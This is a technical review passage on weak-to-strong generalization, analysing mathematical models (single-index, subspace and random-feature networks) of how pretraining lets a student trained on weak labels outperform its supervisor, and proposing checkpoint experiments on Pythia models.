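Each checkpoint would need four sets of labels: correct labels, weak labels from a real supervisor, correct labels with random errors added, and shuffled labels. The random errors should make the third set as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels, so that a difference in results between the two sets would show the effect of systematic mistakes. Correct labels would provide the missing upper bound on performance, and shuffled labels would expose flaws in the test.

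Researchers should train each student twice, once with only a linear layer trained on the frozen pretrained weights and once with all the weights fine-tuned. If only the fine-tuned student succeeds, the model had the information, but not in a form that a linear layer could learn to extract with those labels. The probe should use the same examples and number of labels as the students, since a probe with far more labels could appear to succeed at an earlier checkpoint for that reason alone.

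The layer should also be chosen in advance. When Wen and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset, even a random predictor had an average correlation of 0.4 with generalization. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by mainly reporting the last layer, but a concept may first become readable in a different layer. Choosing the layer on separate data would avoid both problems.

A small version of the experiment could use a model the size of Pythia-1B, pretrained for 10,000 steps. This would take about 1% of the compute of the full Pythia-6.9B run, and saving a checkpoint every 250 steps would date each change to within about half a billion tokens. A model that small might store too few of the invented facts, so the researchers would first need to check that it can recall them.

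## Mathematical models of pretraining as preparation for weak labels

In a mathematical model, unlike a checkpoint experiment, researchers can choose exactly what pretraining provides: a good starting direction, a smaller search space, or nothing. They can then prove what training on weak labels achieves from there.

### A model with one dominant direction

Yao and colleagues accompany their Pythia and OLMo curves with a single-index model, in which the correct label depends on the input through one number. The inputs are random vectors x with d coordinates. They vary equally in every direction except one, v, where the variance is 1 + λ instead of 1. The correct label is

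y = f(v\*·x)

where v\* is the target direction, which carries the concept, and f is a fixed curve. All direction vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is their correlation, or the cosine of the angle between them. The alignment ρ = |v·v\*| measures how relevant the dominant direction is to the task.

The weak supervisor's labels are f(v_weak·x), which use the right curve f but the wrong direction v_weak, whose correlation γ with v\* is positive. The student computes f(w·x). After each example, it takes a gradient step on w to reduce its squared error on the weak label, then rescales w to length 1. It sees each example once. The number of examples is proportional to d, which fits the language-model experiments fairly well, since those students had 4,000 weak labels and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

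Yao and colleagues model pretraining, which uses inputs without labels, as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction v in which N pretraining inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction. PCA cannot distinguish v from −v, so the weak labels determine the sign, which takes one bit of information.

In high dimensions, PCA finds only noise until the number of inputs, N, exceeds d/λ², when it starts to detect v. If λ = 1, its correlation with v is √((N − d)/(N + d)), which is 0 at N = d, 0.58 at 2d and 0.90 at 10d. The student's starting correlation with v\* is ρ times as large. Both correlations go through a true phase transition, rising sharply from the threshold and then levelling off.

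### Why a random start fails

Yao and colleagues assume that the concept is hard in a specific sense. Averaged over the inputs, the curve f has no slope and no curvature:

E[f′(z)] = 0 and E[f″(z)] = 0, with z = v\*·x

An example is f(z) = z³ − 3z when z has variance 1. It rises, falls and rises again, and no straight line or parabola fits it better than a constant does.

With such a curve, the pull toward v\* nearly disappears when w is almost perpendicular to v\*. For the cubic, the pull is proportional to the square of their correlation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 1/√4096 = 0.016 with v\*, an angle of 89 degrees. The square of that is about 0.0002, so the noise from individual examples is much larger than the pull. Yao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues to show that in very high dimensions the student finishes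 as far from v\* as it started, even when it trains on correct labels. Any supervisor with a fixed positive correlation with v\* then outperforms the student.

This failure depends on the label budget and on the concept being hard. With the cubic, training from a random start needs on the order of d² examples, or about 17 million in 4,096 dimensions. If f has an overall slope, the pull does not vanish at a random start, and a number of examples proportional to d can be enough. Human preferences that partly follow vocabulary or length may well be easy in this sense.

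### The pull toward the truth

Closer to v\*, the gradient becomes useful. Yao and colleagues prove that there is a region around v\*, containing every w whose correlation with v\* is at least some constant τ, where the gradient g of the weak-label loss satisfies

g·(w − v\*) ≥ μD² − φD

Here D is the distance between w and v\*, μ measures how strongly the loss on correct labels curves upward around v\*, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can change the gradient. When D is greater than φ/μ, the right-hand side is positive, and a small step against the gradient brings the student closer to v\*. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, this is guaranteed at any distance above 0.2, or about 11 degrees. At smaller distances, the supervisor's errors can move the student away from v\*.

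If pretraining puts the student inside the region, and the bias and learning rate are small enough, its expected error after T steps satisfies

E[D²] ≤ q(2 − 2τ) + (1 − q)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + a remainder, with q = (1 − δμ/d)^T

- 2 − 2τ is the squared distance from v\* to the edge of the region, the worst allowed starting point.
- q is the weight on that starting error. It begins at 1 and shrinks with every step.
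- 7δG/μ is the noise from learning one example at a time. The learning rate is δ/d, and G limits the size of the gradients. A lower rate reduces this term but makes q shrink more slowly.
- 2φ²/μ² is the floor set by the supervisor's bias, which more training cannot remove.
- The remainder goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows.

The bound shows that the student stays close to the truth, but it doesn't generally show that the student beats its supervisor. A student with w = v_weak would fit the weak labels perfectly, so g is zero at v_weak. If v_weak lies inside the region, the inequality above then implies that the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ², which is half the bias term in the student's floor.

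A supervisor outside the region would perform worse than every student inside it, and Yao and colleagues argue that the supervisor is not guaranteed to be inside. But their limit on φ makes an outside supervisor hard to find. For the cubic, and data with only a weak dominant direction, the limit requires the supervisor to be within roughly a quarter of the distance from v\* to the region's edge.

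### How close the student has to start

Yao and colleagues calculated the guaranteed size of the region for three curves and ran simulations. The table compares those angles with a random start.

| Direction | Correlation with v\* | Angle from v\* |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in 4,096 dimensions | 0.016 | 89° |
| Worst start that succeeded in the learning-rate simulation | 0.40 | 66° |
| Supervisor in that simulation | 0.50 | 60° |
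| Student in the simulation of the region | about 0.65 | about 50° |
| Edge of the widest proved region | 0.994 | 6.1° |
| Edge of the narrowest proved region | 0.9999 | 0.6° |

The proof covers only students that have almost finished learning the concept. Even 6.1 degrees is generous, because it comes from a smoothed version of a curve with an overall slope. Of the three curves, only the one with the 0.6-degree region has neither slope nor curvature on average. For that curve, the theorem also requires such a low learning rate that 4,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions would reduce q by about three billionths. These are worst-case guarantees, and Yao and colleagues say they are very conservative. The theorem does establish that the region stays the same size as d grows, while a random start gets closer to 90 degrees.

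Yao and colleagues say that the region extends to about 50 degrees in practice, but that angle comes from their choice of ρ. They fixed ρ at 0.65, a correlation that corresponds to 49.5 degrees, and PCA found v almost exactly. They then measured the gradient at that angle without looking for the region's edge. The pull toward the truth there was slightly smaller than φ, so the supervisor's bias could have cancelled it in the worst case.

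The simulated tasks were also easier than those in the theorem. One used f(z) = 2 tanh³(z), which always increases with z. Others used the cubic, but their dominant direction was so strong that z had a variance well above 1 whenever ρ was substantial. This larger variance gives the cubic an overall slope.

### What the weak labels add

In their simulation of how learning rates affect training, Yao and colleagues included a student whose starting correlation was only 0.4, worse than its supervisor's 0.5. At very low learning rates, it stayed where it started. At rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, it ended up more accurate than the supervisor, as did the students with higher starting correlations. Above about 0.01, every student ended up at roughly a right angle to the target. Yao and colleagues conclude that success does not depend only on good initialization.

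How can a poor starting point and a poor supervisor produce a better student? Apart from random noise, each update combines three directions: the student's current w, the dominant direction v and the supervisor's v_weak. A student that starts at v can therefore only mix v with v_weak. If their errors point in unrelated directions, mixing cancels part of each, much as averaging two independent measurements does. The highest correlation with v\* that any mixture can reach is

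r = √((ρ² + γ² − 2ρ²γ²) / (1 − ρ²γ²))

With the supervisor at 60 degrees (γ = 0.5), the possible gains are:

| Alignment ρ | Student's start | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 59.6° |
| 0.4 | 66° | 54° |
| 0.7 | 46° | 41° |
| 0.9 | 26° | 25° |

The student that started at a correlation of 0.4 could thus beat its supervisor by about six degrees. A student that started at 0.1 had almost nothing to gain, and students with that alignment failed in the simulations. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were closer to the truth than their supervisor before they saw a weak label. Yao and colleagues followed such students for 2,000 steps and describe them as breaking through the supervisor's level, but pretraining had put them past it, so the student that started at 0.4 is better evidence that weak labels can help.

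The possible gain in the formula also grows smoothly with ρ, with no sharp threshold. To get that gain, the student has to stop training near the best mixture, because w = v_weak fits the weak labels perfectly. In the long simulations, students' errors did drift slowly back toward the supervisor's.

Language models may benefit less, because supervisor and student usually learn from similar text. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, v and v_weak have a correlation of 0.2. If shared pretraining data raised that correlation to 0.8, the best mixture would be the supervisor itself, and training on the weak labels could not make the student better than the supervisor.

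### A subspace instead of a direction

PCA gives the student one specific direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that, for each task, pretraining supplies only an s-dimensional subspace containing the concept's direction. The student must use the weak labels to find the direction within that subspace.

Their strong model is a network with a group of neurons for each task. At the start, the neurons for the target task point in random directions within the right subspace. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned the target direction well. The strong model generates its own inputs, which fall almost entirely within the subspace, and the supervisor scores them.

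Before training, the algorithm limits the size of each score y and replaces it with y·e^y, which helps when the concept is hard to learn. In the simulation, f is a symmetric fourth-degree curve, for which the pull toward the target without this transformation is proportional to the cube of the correlation. The transformed scores have some curvature on average, which makes the pull proportional to the correlation itself, so a weak initial signal can grow.

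Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons reach a correlation of at least 1 − ε with the target direction after about

s^(3/2) + s/ε + 1/ε²

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of input dimensions d appears only in the ignored logarithms. With ε around 1/√s, the total is about s^(3/2). Ordinary training without the subspace would need about d³ examples for the curve in the simulation.

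They tested this with d = 1,024 and s = 128, where a random direction in the subspace is typically 85 degrees from the target. After 10,000 steps, suitable target neurons reached a correlation of about 0.95, and neurons for a second task kept their original direction. With fine-tuning on correct labels, the model had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps, and the second task's neurons had moved toward the target.

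The fine-tuned network received inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and untransformed labels, so the advantage came from the choice of inputs and the label transformation, not from weak labels being better than correct ones. The theorem also doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task, because the supervisor's own errors limit how small ε can be. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target and keeps other abilities that the supervisor lacks, which is different from achieving a positive PGR.

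The result shows why eliciting and teaching are hard to separate. Before training on the weak labels, the target neurons point in random directions, so the student learns something new from the labels. But it can learn this from few examples only because pretraining has ruled out most of the possible directions. The dimension s measures how much the student still has to learn, from s = 1, where the labels only determine a sign (as when PCA finds v\* exactly), to s = d, where pretraining has ruled out no directions.

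### Beating a supervisor without pretraining

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without any pretraining. Both are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, and training changes only the output weights. The student's only advantage is having more neurons.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and the supervisor, trained as well as its size allows, has a squared error of 0.1. Its predictions then contain the target at 90% of its amplitude. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the other 0.09 comes from spurious patterns that the supervisor is too small to avoid. A student that reproduced only the target part of these predictions would have an error of 0.01.

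Early stopping can come close to this. A wide student learns each component of the supervisor's predictions at a different speed, and after time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. Suppose ψ is 1 for the target and 0.01 for the spurious patterns. At t = 1, the student's error is 0.19 because the student has learned too little of the target. The error falls to 0.011 at t = 5, then rises to 0.024 at t = 50 and 0.099 at t = 500, when the student has copied nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes.

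Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at best about the square of the supervisor's, because the student cannot recover the part of the target that is missing from the labels. This limit also applies to a student that trains a new output layer from zero on frozen pretrained features, so in this setting better features could not help a frozen checkpoint beat it. The limit doesn't apply to fine-tuning from pretrained weights.

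Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that networks with a common type of neuron can reach this limit, assuming their random features behave like Gaussian ones. The stopping time has to suit the target. If students learn parts of the target at different speeds, one stopping time may not suit every part, which can reduce the gain.

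Regularization, which discourages large weights, can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise in its training data. A student with a well-chosen penalty can remove part of that noise, even if it has the same features. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the supervisor's best penalty is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is 0.25 or higher, the student cannot outperform it this way.

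The other two mechanisms do use pretraining. In one, the student has learned features that align with the task, and if they align well enough, it can beat even a supervisor with the best penalty. In the other, the task combines an easy component, such as the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language, with a hard one, such as logical reasoning. The supervisor learns only the easy component. The student learned the hard component in pretraining and learns the easy one from the weak labels, as long as it stops training before it forgets the hard one.

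*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) goes further in removing differences between the supervisor and the student. Both use the same features and training rule, with no penalty. The student can still outperform the supervisor, and whether it does depends entirely on how many examples the supervisor labels for it.

Yao and colleagues reply that such results prove weak-to-strong generalization is possible under particular assumptions, whereas pretraining is what makes it reliable in large language models. This reply is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim in their abstract, where they call pretraining "the essential prerequisite". Their own theorem also depends on special assumptions, including a hard concept and a label budget proportional to d.

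Differences in the number of weak labels explain much of the apparent conflict. The student models that Medvedev and colleagues study in effect have unlimited weak labels, because they train on the supervisor's predictions for every possible input. Pretraining matters more when labels are scarce, because it reduces how much the student has to learn from them.

### Predictions for checkpoints

| Mathematical model | What pretraining supplies | What checkpoints should show |
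|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | A starting direction | Early checkpoints fail even on correct labels, then improve once pretraining detects the dominant direction |
| Awano and Suzuki | A subspace containing the concept | The number of weak labels needed falls as the subspace narrows |
| Moniri and Hassani, easy and hard components | The hard component | Early checkpoints learn what the supervisor knows, and later ones overtake it |
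| Medvedev and colleagues | Nothing | Even an untrained model can win with enough capacity, enough labels and early stopping |

The earliest Pythia students failed, which suggests that a larger model is not enough by itself when it is trained on only 4,000 labels with a fixed recipe. This result doesn't distinguish between the first three rows.

The link Yao and colleagues draw between their theorem and linear probes is loose. In the single-index model, pretraining changes the student's starting weights but not the inputs x, so a probe trained on x would score the same at every checkpoint. For a hard concept, f can have no overall slope, in which case a linear regression from x to the label learns nothing, however many labels it has. The theorem therefore supports the idea that pretraining provides a good starting point, but not the idea that weak labels start to work when a concept becomes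 linearly available. A model of linear availability would need hidden states that change during pretraining, for example through a gradual increase in λ or ρ.

How closely the theorem applies also depends on the type of training. When a new output layer is trained on a frozen language model, the features are good, but the new layer does not start near the right answer. Fine-tuning is closer to the theorem's setting because it starts from pretrained weights, although it too usually begins with a new output layer.

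The assumption of a single dominant direction is also doubtful. The directions in which a language model's hidden states vary most may reflect word frequency or position in the text more than helpfulness. If so, PCA would find a direction with a small ρ however long pretraining lasted. A subspace that contains helpfulness among many other concepts seems more realistic, but Awano and Suzuki's theorem also requires the model to generate inputs from that subspace. Yao and colleagues' language-model experiments used a fixed set of dialogues rather than generated inputs.

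Varying the number of weak labels at each checkpoint would help distinguish these accounts. If the s^(3/2) rule held exactly, 4,000 labels would be enough for a subspace of about 250 dimensions and 40,000 for one of about 1,170. Ten times as many labels should therefore make weak supervision work at a noticeably earlier checkpoint. If a direction instead becomes available abruptly during pretraining, extra labels should make little difference before then, unless there are enough to learn a hard concept from scratch. If an untrained checkpoint failed to outperform its supervisor with 4,000 labels but succeeded with 400,000, that would show that pretraining had reduced the number of labels needed rather than provided something that more labels could not.
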